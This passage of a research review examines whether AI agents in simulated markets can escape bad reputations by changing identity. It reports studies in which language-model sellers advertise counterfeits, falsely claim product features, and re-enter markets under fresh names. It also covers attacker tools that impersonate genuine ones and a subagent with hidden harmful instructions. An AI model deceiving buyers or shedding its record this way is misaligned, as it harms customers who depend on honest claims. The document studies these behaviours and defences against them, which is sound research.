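| Same | Unrelated | No | 0 (2) | 2 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (20) | 0 (0) |
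| Same | Unrelated | Yes | 0 (22) | 12 (0) | 40 (0) | 60 (22) | 28 (0) |
| Same | Copied | No | 0 (22) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (46) | 0 (0) |
| Same | Copied | Yes | 6 (94) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 84 (16) | 100 (0) |
| Unrelated | Copied | Yes | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 22 (0) |
| Unrelated | Official-sounding | Yes | 0 (22) | 4 (0) | 20 (0) | 42 (56) | 50 (0) |

The models almost never chose the attacker's tool when it copied only the genuine tool's name. They also didn't choose it when it copied both the name and the description but its inputs didn't fit the task. When the name and description were copied and the inputs did fit, three of the five models chose the attacker's tool every time. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always asked the user, which avoids a silent mistake but leaves the user to find out which provider is genuine. With the same name and suitable inputs, Sonnet 5 chose the attacker's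 tool in 26% of trials when the description claimed approval in official-sounding language, compared with 6% when the description was a plain copy.

The rows with a matching name concern impersonation. The last row is closer to rotation, since the attacker's name is unrelated to the trusted tool's and the attacker is chosen for its good description. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated this combination with five unrelated names, the average rate was 70% for DeepSeek V3, 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% for GPT-5.4, 20% for Qwen3.7 Max and zero for Claude Sonnet 5. These names were deliberately unsuitable, with no words about data, fetching or storage. An operator who renames a tool would choose a more fitting name, such as Linden Quotes for a price feed, but none of the 12 combinations includes a new name that suits the task.

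Each trial was separate, so the models had no chance to learn that the attacker's tool was bad. The rates measure how much trust a tool gets before it has a record. An operator who rotates identities can rewrite the tool's description and keep its inputs the same, and for several of these models that would be enough to compete with an established tool.

### Labels that bring trust with them

The Beta rule gives every unknown identifier the same starting trust, but a language model's starting trust depends partly on the label, because some labels already have associations for the model.

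*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among four subagents. The software that connects them, called a harness, shows the orchestrator a label for each subagent. The label may give the model's name, its tier (a developer's strongest model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the same family of models as the orchestrator. In the paper's benchmark, TrustFork, one subagent has private instructions that lead to harm, such as running a clean-up script that deletes too much. The other three work in the user's interest. In some tasks, the labels are false.

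The benchmark has 1,890 tasks and produced 27,826 valid runs. With true family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the family and outsider labels were swapped, it did so in 74.6%. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the system did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Orchestrators generally favoured their own family, and in mixed groups they gave the subagent from their true family about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an equal share.

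The labels alone may not explain the size of these effects. In the examples that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, the models change along with their labels. A language model also scored the runs, although its scores agreed fairly well with human experts' scores on a sample of 96.

Orchestrators often kept to their first choice despite evidence against the subagent. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still followed it in 72.0% of cases, averaged across 16 combinations of model and harness. After contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the displayed model names raised the rate at which orchestrators adopted the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%.

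Mao and colleagues tested a defence that security engineers call attestation, which means proving that the labels are true. They tried it with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, and the harm left at the end of a task went up. On their scale, where higher is worse, the score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in the OpenCode harness, from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, and from 16.7 to 16.9 in OpenClaw. They attribute the rise to attestation keeping the label and making it more credible. A true label identifies the model a subagent runs on, but the danger came from the subagent's private instructions, which the label did not cover. Similarly, the firm's agent would learn nothing about the quality of Linden Quotes' prices from proof that it was really dealing with Linden Quotes.

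The evidence for this explanation is limited. The change in OpenClaw is negligible, and hiding the labels altogether also raised the harm score slightly in OpenCode and Pi, to 18.1 and 22.1. Only the rise in OpenCode is clearly larger than the rise from hiding the labels. Hiding them did improve most other measures, including how often the orchestrator overlooked a risk.

For an operator that rotates identities, the main lesson of TrustFork is that a new name may earn trust before the first deal if it suggests a respected developer or a stronger model. Mao and colleagues tested labels for AI models, not for shops or data sellers, so we don't yet know whether a well-chosen brand name has the same effect in a market.

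### No direct test of a renamed counterfeit

To test rotation directly, researchers would let an agent learn from feedback that a tool is counterfeit, then rename the tool and count how often the agent uses it again. No published study appears to have done this with a single agent, so the evidence that renaming defeats an agent's memory is indirect. A good test would also need a genuine new tool for comparison, because an agent that avoided the renamed tool might have recognised it or might distrust all unfamiliar tools.

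In the simulated market of Karten and colleagues, buyers can see their last ten purchases and the true quality of each. But the simulation hides the sellers' identities from them, so they cannot learn to avoid a seller by name.

The closest experiment on individual agents uses tools that are not deceptive. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_x9", and the agents had to learn what each one did by trying it. Each episode had five tasks. In one version, the benchmark reassigned some of the names between tasks, so a tool the agent already understood had a different name, and its old name belonged to another tool.

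Across 15 models, agents solved all five tasks in an average of 32% of episodes with stable names and 23% with changing ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45% to zero. Agents often kept testing their old beliefs or tried every tool again instead of working out how the names had moved. The strongest models did much better, with Claude Sonnet 5 completing every episode in both versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro completing 90% with changing names.

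Toh and colleagues also gave four of the models a persistent memory, which raised their completion rate with changing names by 14 percentage points on average. The memory worked well only if the agents regularly removed old notes, because outdated beliefs otherwise persisted. But removing old notes can leave an agent unprepared for a returning cheat, because a note about a name that has disappeared from the market looks outdated and may be the only record of how the cheat behaved.

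The benchmark is easier for the agent than rotation in one respect, because its tools behave the same under every name and nobody is trying to disguise them. A strong model can therefore identify a renamed tool by using it, which takes a few extra actions. The firm's agent could test Linden Quotes in the same way, but each trial would mean buying again from the operator of Ferrow Data.

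## When abandoning a name pays

The operator of Ferrow Data first decides whether to cheat, knowing that it could take a new name afterwards. Once buyers have found out about the false prices, it decides whether a new name is worth the trouble.

Renaming is the simpler decision. The old name no longer earns anything, so a new one pays if it brings in more than it costs. At the investment firm's settings and one cent per sale, a new name brings in $2 from 100 buyers who keep their records private, but only two cents if they share their ratings. If a name costs ten cents, rotation would make money against the buyers who keep their records private and lose money against those who share. If names are free, it makes money against both.

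### The break-even condition

A seller in good standing also has honest income to lose. For such a seller, cheating pays when

*g* − *k* + *d* × (value of a new name) > value of staying honest

Here *g* is what the seller gains from cheating once, and *k* is the cost of a new name. The discount factor *d* is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth today. Each "value" is the discounted sum of all later profits.

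Suppose an honest seller earns 10 per period and *d* is 0.9. Staying honest is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100. How much the seller must take to come out ahead depends on how soon a new name earns money:

- If the new name earns the full 10 from the next period, it is worth 90 today. Cheating pays whenever *g* is above 10 + *k*, because the seller gives up only one period's profit and the cost of the name.
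- If the new name earns nothing for five periods, perhaps because buyers offer every newcomer poor terms, it is worth about 53 today, and *g* must exceed about 47 + *k*.
- If the seller can never return, *g* must exceed 100.

The five-period wait deters this seller as much as an extra charge of 37 for a new name would.

A seller that gains by cheating once also gains by cheating again, because it is back in its old position as soon as the new name earns full profit. With a five-period wait, *g* at 60 and *k* at 1, always staying honest is worth 100, cheating once and then staying honest is worth 112, and cheating each time a new name reaches full profit is worth 126.

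### What restarting has cost real sellers

In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, one of the two dominant dark-web markets for illegal drugs, took the site offline and stole about $34 million in bitcoin from its users. Many sellers moved to the other large market, Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) tracked these sellers by their public encryption keys, which they kept using after the move. Economists could therefore measure what a seller loses by starting over.

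The sellers' prices fell gradually, by up to 9% on average after seven to nine weeks. They recovered after 12 to 13 weeks, which is also how long a new seller takes to earn a high rating. The sellers lost an average of $4,800 in revenue. By the break-even condition, a seller in this market could gain from cheating and restarting if cheating brought in at least $4,800 plus the cost of the new account, on top of its normal earnings.

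These sellers had good records before the move and kept their keys, so an old customer who checked could have recognised them. A cheat might have lost more than they did, because an operator that wants to escape its record must give up its key as well as its name.

Ordinary firms also abandon names. McDevitt (2011) found in *Names and Reputations* that a residential plumbing firm with a complaint record one standard deviation above the average was 133.2% more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or close, which fits the condition because they probably had more to lose. Firms that had spent more on advertising and similar investments tended to change their names rather than close.

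### A better name attracts more to steal

So far *g* has been the same for every seller, but a trusted seller handles more business and so can take more. Gatta and colleagues built a model around this. It applies best to agents that hold or pass on other people's money, since a seller of one-cent data can take only a cent at a time.

In the model, a record's level and maturity each run from 0 to 1, and demand rises with both. In the numerical examples, demand is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so a seller with a perfect level but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum demand. Evidence from Agora supports treating the two separately. According to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), sellers with more reviews charged higher prices, whatever their rating.

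In each period, the model works as follows:

1. The seller's record determines how much business it handles.
2. If the seller is honest, it earns a fee on that business and chooses how much to spend on quality. Better service gradually raises its level, and more activity raises its maturity.
3. If the seller cheats, it takes a share of the business it is handling, pays a reset cost and starts the next period with a worse record. Gatta and colleagues call this a one-shot deviation.

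They define temptation as the value of cheating now minus the value of staying honest now. The seller cheats when temptation is above zero. This is the same break-even condition as before, except that *g* grows with the seller's reputation.

In the main example, a cheat takes 70% of the business it handles, while an honest seller earns a 6% fee. The reset cost is 0.05, where 1 is the amount of business the most trusted seller handles. A new name starts with a level and a maturity of 0.01, so it attracts 1% of the maximum business.

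The model has an exact solution if records change so slowly that they are practically fixed. Write *θ* for the share a cheat can take and *f* for the fee. Without stakes, temptation then rises with reputation if

*θ* > *f* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The right-hand side is the fee on one unit of business, added up over all future periods. When *d* is 0.9, it is 0.60, less than the 0.70 that a cheat can take. The table uses the exact solution to compare a small seller with a large one.

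| Business handled | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.585 |

The small seller stays honest because the reset cost is larger than its gain from cheating. The large seller cheats, even though it loses nearly all its future business. Sellers switch from honesty to cheating when their business reaches about 0.45, so a seller that starts out honest can become a danger by earning a good reputation.

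Evolution may be an example. It was the largest market of its kind and was known for stability and professionalism, and its users kept a lot of money in accounts its administrators controlled.

For a more patient seller, with *d* at 0.95, the fees on one unit of business are worth 1.20 over time, well above the 0.70 that a cheat can take, so a better reputation strengthens honesty. With these fees and shares, the effect of reputation on honesty reverses at a *d* of about 0.91.

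Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for records that do change. When the latest period had a weight of 0.1%, the results closely matched the exact solution. The match worsened as they raised the weight towards 20%. A better reputation then increased the temptation to cheat for some records and reduced it for others, so the model doesn't predict that the best-known sellers are always the most likely to cheat.

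### Keeping a damaged name

A seller that cheats can also keep its old name and accept the bad rating. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally the best choice for fewer records when the seller had to restart under a new name than when it kept the old one.

This happens because one bad rating does little harm to a long record. Suppose a seller has a level and a maturity of 0.9, and the latest period has a weight of 10%. The seller loses about 5% of its business if it cheats once and keeps its name, but about 99% if it has to start again.

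A seller in the model cannot choose between the two outcomes, but a real operator can pick whichever leaves it better off. It will keep a name that is only slightly damaged and drop one that is ruined, so the model does not show that renaming helps keep sellers honest.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models software agents that may overcharge their customers. In the model, if a seller can reset its identity, the future penalty for misconduct can't exceed the cost of the reset, however much income the old reputation was worth. Harsher ratings strengthen the penalty only up to that limit, beyond which they only give the operator a reason to rename.

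### What a stake adds

A stake is money that a seller deposits and loses if it is shown to have cheated. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the stake is a fixed percentage of the business the seller handles. It reduces what a cheat can keep, but it also costs honest sellers the return they could have earned on the money elsewhere.

A fairly small stake can be enough to deter cheating. In the main example, if *d* is 0.9 and the locked money could have earned 3% per period, the exact solution shows that a stake of about 8% of the business keeps even the largest seller honest, although a cheat can take 70%. Future fees already provide most of the deterrence, so the stake only has to supply the rest. In the numerical solution for slowly changing records, cheating also disappeared as Gatta and colleagues raised the stake from zero to 30%.

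Locking up money costs an honest seller the return it could have earned elsewhere. At a return of 3% per period, locking up 100 costs the honest seller 3 per period, or 30 over all future periods when *d* is 0.9, while a cheat loses the whole 100. If the return is 7.5% and *d* is 0.95, the honest seller's total cost is 150, which is more than the cheat loses. The honest seller loses more than the cheat whenever the return is higher than 1 − *d*.

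In that situation, a larger stake makes cheating relatively more attractive to sellers with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues prove that it still doesn't turn honest sellers into cheats if records are practically fixed. Their model assumes that the fee rate is higher than the return on locked money, so in these cases a large seller's future fees are already worth more than it could steal. If locking up the stake cost more than the fee, a larger stake might create new cheats, but they leave that case to later work.

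In the model, a larger stake also never raises the quality chosen by sellers that never cheat, and may reduce it. A seller improves its service to win more business, but each unit of business earns less when part of the fee goes towards the cost of the stake. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A market can also reduce the cost of the stake by paying a return on the locked money or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

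### Operators who ignore the future

These results assume that operators weigh future income against immediate gain. Evidence from eBay suggests many sellers respond to the value of their reputation. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that a seller's weekly sales growth dropped from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave.

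In their 2006 working paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu explain this pattern with a model in which sellers work hard to protect a perfect record and less hard once they lose it. To test whether the ratings themselves affected sales, they also looked at cases in which a buyer mistakenly left a negative rating with a comment full of praise. Among 41 sellers whose first negative rating was such a mistake, sales growth fell from about 14% to −12%. This is good evidence that buyers react to ratings, but weaker evidence that sellers plan ahead.

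The data track accounts rather than people, so some sellers who left may have come back under new names. An early version of the model by Cabral and Hortaçsu suggests that sellers with bad records might do this. Bad sellers on Agora also left the market instead of accepting lower prices, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*.

If an operator cares only about the present, *d* is zero and the threat of lost business does not deter it. In the first example, such a seller cheats whenever *g* is above 10, even if it can never return. Xie likewise finds that the prospect of future business does not restrain a short-sighted seller.

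A stake still deters cheating, because a seller that cheats loses it at once, but it must be much larger. In Gatta and colleagues' main example, a short-sighted seller that pays the reset cost stays honest only if the stake is about 61% of its business, compared with 8% for the patient seller. A seller that plans to leave for good, and so has no reset cost to pay, needs a stake of about 66%.

### An unknown discount factor

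A market's designers can't observe how patient each operator is. Gatta and colleagues point out that *d* also depends on how often customers arrive, because a busy seller has shorter periods and therefore a *d* closer to 1. The table shows how much a seller with an honest profit of 10 must take for cheating to pay, at three values of *d*.

| Discount factor | New name earns full profit at once | New name earns nothing for five periods | Seller can never return |
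|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 + *k* | 19.7 + *k* | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 + *k* | 46.9 + *k* | 100 |
| 0.99 | 10 + *k* | 58.5 + *k* | 1,000 |

Permanent exclusion deters a patient seller 50 times as strongly as an impatient one. The deterrent effect of a five-period wait varies much less with patience and can never exceed 60, the profit from the current period and the next five. So even a very patient seller has little to fear from losing its name if it can rebuild quickly.

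Cheaper names make it easier for a cheater to come out ahead, whatever the value of *d*. Faster recovery does too, unless the operator completely ignores the future. A better reputation can encourage honesty at one value of *d* and discourage it at another.

### Cheating that nobody notices

Both calculations also assume that buyers always notice cheating. If they notice it with probability *p*, the seller keeps its name and its income the rest of the time. With a five-period wait and *d* at 0.9, cheating then pays when

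*g* > 10 + *p* × (37 + *k*)

The threshold is about 47 + *k* if buyers notice every time, 28 + *k*/2 if they notice half the time and 14 + *k*/10 if they notice one time in ten. Under permanent exclusion, the threshold falls from 100 to 55 to 19. Similarly, in Xie's model, an excessive price harms the seller's future business only if the buyer can attribute it to that seller.

Rotation is mainly useful to sellers whose buyers discover the cheating. The seller of a functional counterfeit, whose outputs match those of the genuine tool, might rarely be caught and so keep one name and a good record for years.

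Slow discovery also helps a cheat, because it can keep taking money until it is found out. When Evolution's administrators froze withdrawals, they blamed technical difficulties, and traders on discussion forums took two to three days to start realising what was happening.

The stake needed to deter cheating depends heavily on how often cheating is detected. In the example where a stake of 8% was enough, the necessary stake rises to about 18% if one in ten cheats goes unnoticed. If half go unnoticed, the stake must be slightly larger than the seller's entire business. A seller who cheats undetected keeps both the money and the name, so the threat of losing future fees no longer provides most of the deterrence.

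An honest seller with a large stake can also lose more to a false complaint. Gatta and colleagues do not model false complaints, and they leave random feedback and dishonest evaluators to future research.

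## Simulated markets where sellers can change identity

The break-even condition describes a seller that calculates whether it would gain from a new name. A language model running a shop may not do this calculation, and its buyers may not react to ratings as the calculation assumes. Researchers have begun to study both sellers and buyers in simulated markets. Two of these markets let a seller drop its record and start again. Two others keep the same sellers throughout, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent fails to learn because of identity changes, forgetting or inattention.

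### A used-car market with replaceable sellers

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten and colleagues simulated a market in which twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps. Language models play both roles. Each car is in poor, fair, good or mint condition, and only its seller knows which. At each step, a buyer sees up to five listings with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and can bid on one or pass. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true condition and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's rating is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

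One dishonest operator controls zero, three, six or nine of the twelve sellers, depending on the set-up. All its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better and uses five writing styles to make its listings read differently. When an identity's rating falls below 0.3, the simulation replaces it with a new one rated 0.8. Karten and colleagues ran each set-up with three random seeds and tried Gemini, Claude Sonnet and GPT models as buyers.

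The cheating seller took less than 5% of the market's revenue when it had three identities, whichever model was buying, and between 10% and 17% when it had nine. With nine identities, the Claude and GPT buyers lost more to it than the Gemini buyers did. Buyers also turned down more listings, so bids fell from about ten per step with three fraudulent identities to six with nine.

These revenue shares are low for an operator that runs a quarter or three quarters of the sellers, so the buyers must have noticed something. The ratings were a clear signal, since honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the cheat's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But Karten and colleagues found that buyers without special instructions did not use this gap systematically. According to the abstract of an earlier version, buyers detect fraud from descriptions and pricing patterns. An operator that takes a new name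 can therefore still give itself away if it doesn't change how it writes and prices its listings.

Karten and colleagues then gave buyers a more sceptical prompt, with instructions to compare each price with the normal range for the claimed condition, check the rating against the description, and look for patterns across listings. With six fraudulent identities and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the cheat's revenue share by about 30% in relative terms, while trade stayed roughly the same. The buyers, who had been losing heavily, nearly broke even.

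Training the buyer helped a little more. Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a sceptical buyer alongside eleven untrained ones, and raised the number of fraudulent identities from three to about seven as the model improved. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%. Its purchase rate was 11% for fraudulent sellers and only 17% to 33% for honest ones, so it avoided fraud partly by buying very little.

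### How often the cheat took a new identity

Karten and colleagues don't report how many identities the simulation replaced, but their other results allow a rough estimate. With nine fraudulent identities, six bids per step would produce about 300 sales over a run if every bid led to a sale. If the cheat's share of sales matched its share of revenue, it made 30 to 51 of those sales, or about three to six per identity.

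Suppose the starting rating of 0.8 counts as eight upvotes out of ten. An identity then needs at least six downvotes to fall below 0.3, so the simulation made at most eight replacements in a run and perhaps none. The same calculation for three identities gives at most four replacements. The final ratings are consistent with this estimate, since three or four downvotes would take an identity from 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.5. They don't confirm it, because each replacement enters at 0.8 and raises the average. The estimate also relies on an assumption about how the simulation combines the starting rating with later votes.

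The losses in this market may therefore come mostly from ordinary fraud by sellers that never changed their names. The simulation also replaces identities automatically, so the results cannot show whether a language model would choose to change its identity.

It is also unclear what a buyer could have learned about a particular seller. Karten and colleagues meant the sellers to be anonymous, but a sample prompt in their appendix shows labels such as "seller_3", and they don't say whether a label stays with the same seller. If it doesn't, a buyer can't use its own history to avoid a particular seller, and a seller that changes identity escapes only its public rating.

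The simulation also has no real newcomers. All the sellers start at 0.8, and the honest ones soon rise towards 1, so late in a run a seller with a rating of 0.8 is probably a replacement for a retired cheat. A buyer could refuse such sellers and lose almost nothing. In a market where honest sellers also keep arriving, the same rule would exclude them.

### Sellers that choose to start again

Lei and colleagues let sellers decide whether to change identity. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, GPT-4o (a 2024 model) plays ten sellers and ten buyers, who trade for ten rounds. The market fixes the prices, but sellers can advertise any quality they like.

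| Product | Advertised as | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

A seller can spend $18 on production in each round. That pays for four genuine high-quality products, with a total profit of $16, or nine counterfeits, with a total profit of $54.

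From a certain round onward, sellers could also use a command called "reenter_market", which their instructions described as a way to refresh their brand reputation. They used it an average of 10.6 times per run, out of 100 decisions. Nobody told them to cheat or to re-enter, but the command was on their list of options, so they didn't have to think of re-entering themselves.

Lei and colleagues also interviewed every seller in every round, without letting it remember the questions. When asked whether they would reset their identity, sellers said yes in 63.4% of cases. The wording encouraged this answer. The researchers told every seller, even the honest ones, that it had many negative reviews because of past fraud and could hardly attract buyers. They added that a reset would "clear all your negative reviews and allow you to start from scratch", and mentioned no downside.

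The 63.4% is therefore weak evidence that sellers want to rotate. By the break-even condition, a seller with a worthless name and a free replacement should always take the replacement, yet more than a third of the answers favoured keeping the old identity and trying to repair it. The sellers were more consistent about cheating before they left. When asked about a final round after which the market would delete their reputations, all of them said they would switch to low quality.

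The actual re-entries are better evidence of willingness, but they brought the sellers no extra sales. Buyers bought every product on offer in every run, whatever the seller's rating. Sellers could take only one action per round, so they may even have lost a round of sales by re-entering. They didn't know that ratings had no effect on sales. Their instructions said that a higher rating "may attract more buyers" and that buyers had limited budgets.

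So GPT-4o will sometimes discard a record when a prompt offers the option and suggests that ratings matter. The simulation cannot show whether this benefits the seller or would fool buyers, because the buyers bought everything every seller offered. Lei and colleagues also don't report whether the sellers that re-entered had cheated.

The sellers cheated less than they would have if they cared only about profit. Ratings had no effect on sales, so a purely profit-seeking seller would have sold only counterfeits from the first round. In the runs with interviews, 26% of the products listed were counterfeit.

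### A deposit that a new name does not recover

In a second version of TruthMarketTwin, a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the buyer then received the seller's deposit. A seller with an honest claim got its deposit back.

Write *p* for the probability that a buyer challenges a counterfeit. A seller that backs a counterfeit with a deposit then earns an average of

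6 − 8*p*

per sale, compared with 4 for a genuine product. Honesty pays better once *p* is above one quarter. A challenge is worthwhile for any buyer who thinks the chance of a false claim is above one in eight, and by this stage the buyer has already seen the product.

Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 with ratings and deposits. Sales of genuine high-quality products rose from 216 to 365, the sellers' total profit from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485.

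The deposit applies to each sale separately, so a seller that loses it can't get it back by changing its name. Bad ratings reduce only later sales, and a seller that can easily get a new identity can make that loss temporary, as Gatta and colleagues point out. But the deposit in TruthMarketTwin was voluntary. Since buyers bought everything, a seller interested only in profit would have left the deposit off its counterfeits and kept the full $6. The drop in counterfeits therefore came partly from how GPT-4o responds to the rules, as well as from the money at risk.

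Choosier buyers would strengthen the incentive. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers reject any claim of high quality that isn't backed by a deposit, honest sellers will post deposits and cheats will gain nothing by copying them. A seller with no record could then prove its good faith on its first sale.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the amount of cheating under ratings alone varied widely between experiments. With ratings alone, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeits in the runs with interviews, but 45.8 in the runs that Lei and colleagues compared with deposits. In three further experiments, the researchers gave the sellers a shared channel and posted news there of higher platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. They expected this pressure to encourage fraud, but sellers under ratings alone listed an average of only 7.4 to 9.8 counterfeits. Deposits reduced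 the average to zero under higher fees and to 1.0 in the debt crisis, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war.

An earlier experiment with human buyers supports the general finding. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) ran about 5,000 rounds of sales with 250 participants. The language models acting as sellers deceived less when they could stake money on their claims.

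Sellers in the deposit version of TruthMarketTwin could still re-enter the market, but Lei and colleagues report the number of re-entries only for the version without deposits. We know there were fewer counterfeits with deposits, but not whether deposits made sellers less likely to change identity.

### Buyers that look at the price

A buyer can use its memory of a bad seller only if it recognises the seller, but recognition may not be enough. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this by keeping the buyers' memory the same and changing only the sellers' labels.

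In the simulated market, experts sell services, such as repairs, where the customer doesn't know how much work is needed. Four experts and four customers, all played by GPT-5.1, interact for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the experts can tell which. A treatment that costs the expert 6 solves either problem, while one that costs 2 solves only the small one. A solution is worth 10 to the customer. Customers see the experts' prices, choose one expert or stay away, and then learn their own payoff. Staying away earns them 1.6.

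An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to a customer with a big problem, which leaves the problem unsolved, or by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. The first kind of cheating shows clearly in the customer's history, because a customer whose problem remains unsolved ends the round with a loss.

In some markets, each expert had a numbered label that stayed the same for all 16 rounds. In others, Erlei and Meub used labels without numbers and shuffled them after every round, so customers could not recognise any expert from earlier rounds. This resembles a market in which every seller changes its name every round at no cost. The table gives the averages for 15 markets in each condition.

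| Experts' instructions | Labels | Big problems left unsolved | Average price paid | Customers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | Shuffled | 100% | 3.9 | 160 |
| Maximise own payoff | Fixed | 100% | 4.1 | 55 |
| No stated goal | Shuffled | 99.8% | 4.7 | 103 |
| No stated goal | Fixed | 86.7% | 4.6 | 184 |

Experts told to maximise their own payoff cheated every customer with a big problem, even when the customers could recognise them. When experts kept fixed labels, these customers earned 55 in total, but they would have earned 102 by staying away in every round. Erlei and Meub conclude that the customers looked mainly at the price. They stayed away while prices were high, but most hired an expert once competition lowered them. They did little to punish experts who had cheated them.

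Fixed labels made experts without a stated goal somewhat more honest. In an earlier experiment where people played the same game, fixed identities also had a modest effect, reducing the share of big problems left unsolved from 73% to 64%. The experts' instructions mattered far more than their labels. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care about fairness or about the joint payoff, the share of big problems left unsolved was below 7% with either kind of label.

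The income figures are less reliable than the fraud figures. If experts never solve big problems and half of all problems are big, a customer who pays 3.9 earns about 1.1 per visit on average, less than the 1.6 earned by staying away. Customers should therefore have earned less than 102 in total, yet in the first row of the table they earned 160. They must have had more small problems than expected. Much of the difference between 160 and 55 probably reflects which problems the customers happened to have, so it is not good evidence that fixed labels harm buyers.

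These results suggest that an operator like the one behind Ferrow Data may not need a new name if buyers return to a cheat they recognise as long as its price is low. Rotation does buyers additional harm only once they have learned to avoid known cheats.

However, this market has only one kind of buyer, and its buyers have no shared ratings. The firm's agent in the earlier examples writes an explicit warning and looks it up before each purchase, whereas GPT-5.1 received a growing list of past prices, choices and payoffs and had to draw the lesson itself, which is harder.

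### Merchants that forget the penalty

Memory also affects whether a seller stays honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models act as merchants and write listings for real products. They often falsely claim features, such as waterproofing, to compete with similar listings. The platform doesn't know which claims are true and sees only customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken.

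Every merchant keeps a single rating *r* between 0 and 1 for the whole run, and a lower rating means fewer sales. The rating recovers slowly by itself and falls when complaints are high. In each round, it falls by

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × (complaint rate − *τ*)

if the complaint rate is above *τ*, and not at all otherwise. The constant *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. The allowance *τ*, about 7.5% in the experiments, protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. They kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without the allowance. The term with *λ* makes the penalty heavier for merchants with high ratings, because Yang and colleagues assume that customers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully and so complain less often when it lies. At their value of 3.6, a merchant with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much for the same complaints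 as one with a rating near zero.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues therefore added a note to a merchant's prompt after any round in which its rating fell. The note didn't mention honesty, but told the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. Merchants then removed many of their false claims. When their ratings recovered, the note disappeared and they began to lie again.

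In another version, the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run once a merchant's rating fell. Honesty then became stable. For Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, the two models that lied most, about 20% and 16% of the features they added were false. To check that the reminder of lost ratings and sales was responsible, Yang and colleagues gave other merchants a neutral note at the same moments and no penalty. Compared with the neutral note, the penalty and lasting reminder together reduced the share of added features that were false by about 60 percentage points for Llama and Gemma. The reduction was 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which lied less to begin with.

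Stating the rule in advance worked less well. When the prompt explained in every round that false claims lead to lower ratings and fewer sales, many merchants repeated this reasoning, but about half of the features they added were still false.

The merchants kept the same identities in all these experiments, so renaming did not cause their return to lying. The difference was whether the merchant still had a reminder of its loss. An operator that replaces the agent behind a shop when it renames the shop would remove that reminder along with the bad rating. If the operator keeps the same agent, the agent may remember the penalty, but it could also learn that a new name cancels it.

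Yang and colleagues included merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote, much like a seller with free and instant resets. These merchants continued to lie. The researchers also tested a merchant that tried to keep its complaints just below the allowance, but they did not test one that could escape its rating by changing identity.

Buyers in this market also do not learn from their experience. In a separate test, four models chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with false features added. With a single false feature, Gemma-3-27B preferred the false listing 80% of the time, and the other three did so at least 95% of the time. The buyers had no way to check the claims, so this is not a failure of memory, but it suggests that an operator with no record can attract such buyers with a more impressive description.

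### A market test of rotation

None of these simulations gives both sellers a real choice about renaming and buyers a real choice about whom to trust. A test of rotation would need ratings that affect sales, a known cost for a new name, and buyers who can refuse a seller. It would also need honest newcomers, so that researchers could measure how many good sellers a suspicious buyer turns away.

Researchers could then vary separately whether sellers can change their names and whether buyers keep their memories. If buyers with full memories lose more to cheats that can rename themselves than to cheats with permanent names, the difference measures the harm that rotation does. If the difference is small, most of the losses have another cause. Wiping the buyers' memories would show how much of their protection came from their own experience rather than from public ratings.

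TruthMarketTwin listed re-entry among the sellers' available commands, so we can't learn from it whether an agent would come up with rotation by itself. Researchers could test this by giving a seller the ordinary means of opening a second account, without mentioning ratings, and seeing whether it opens one after its first account loses customers.

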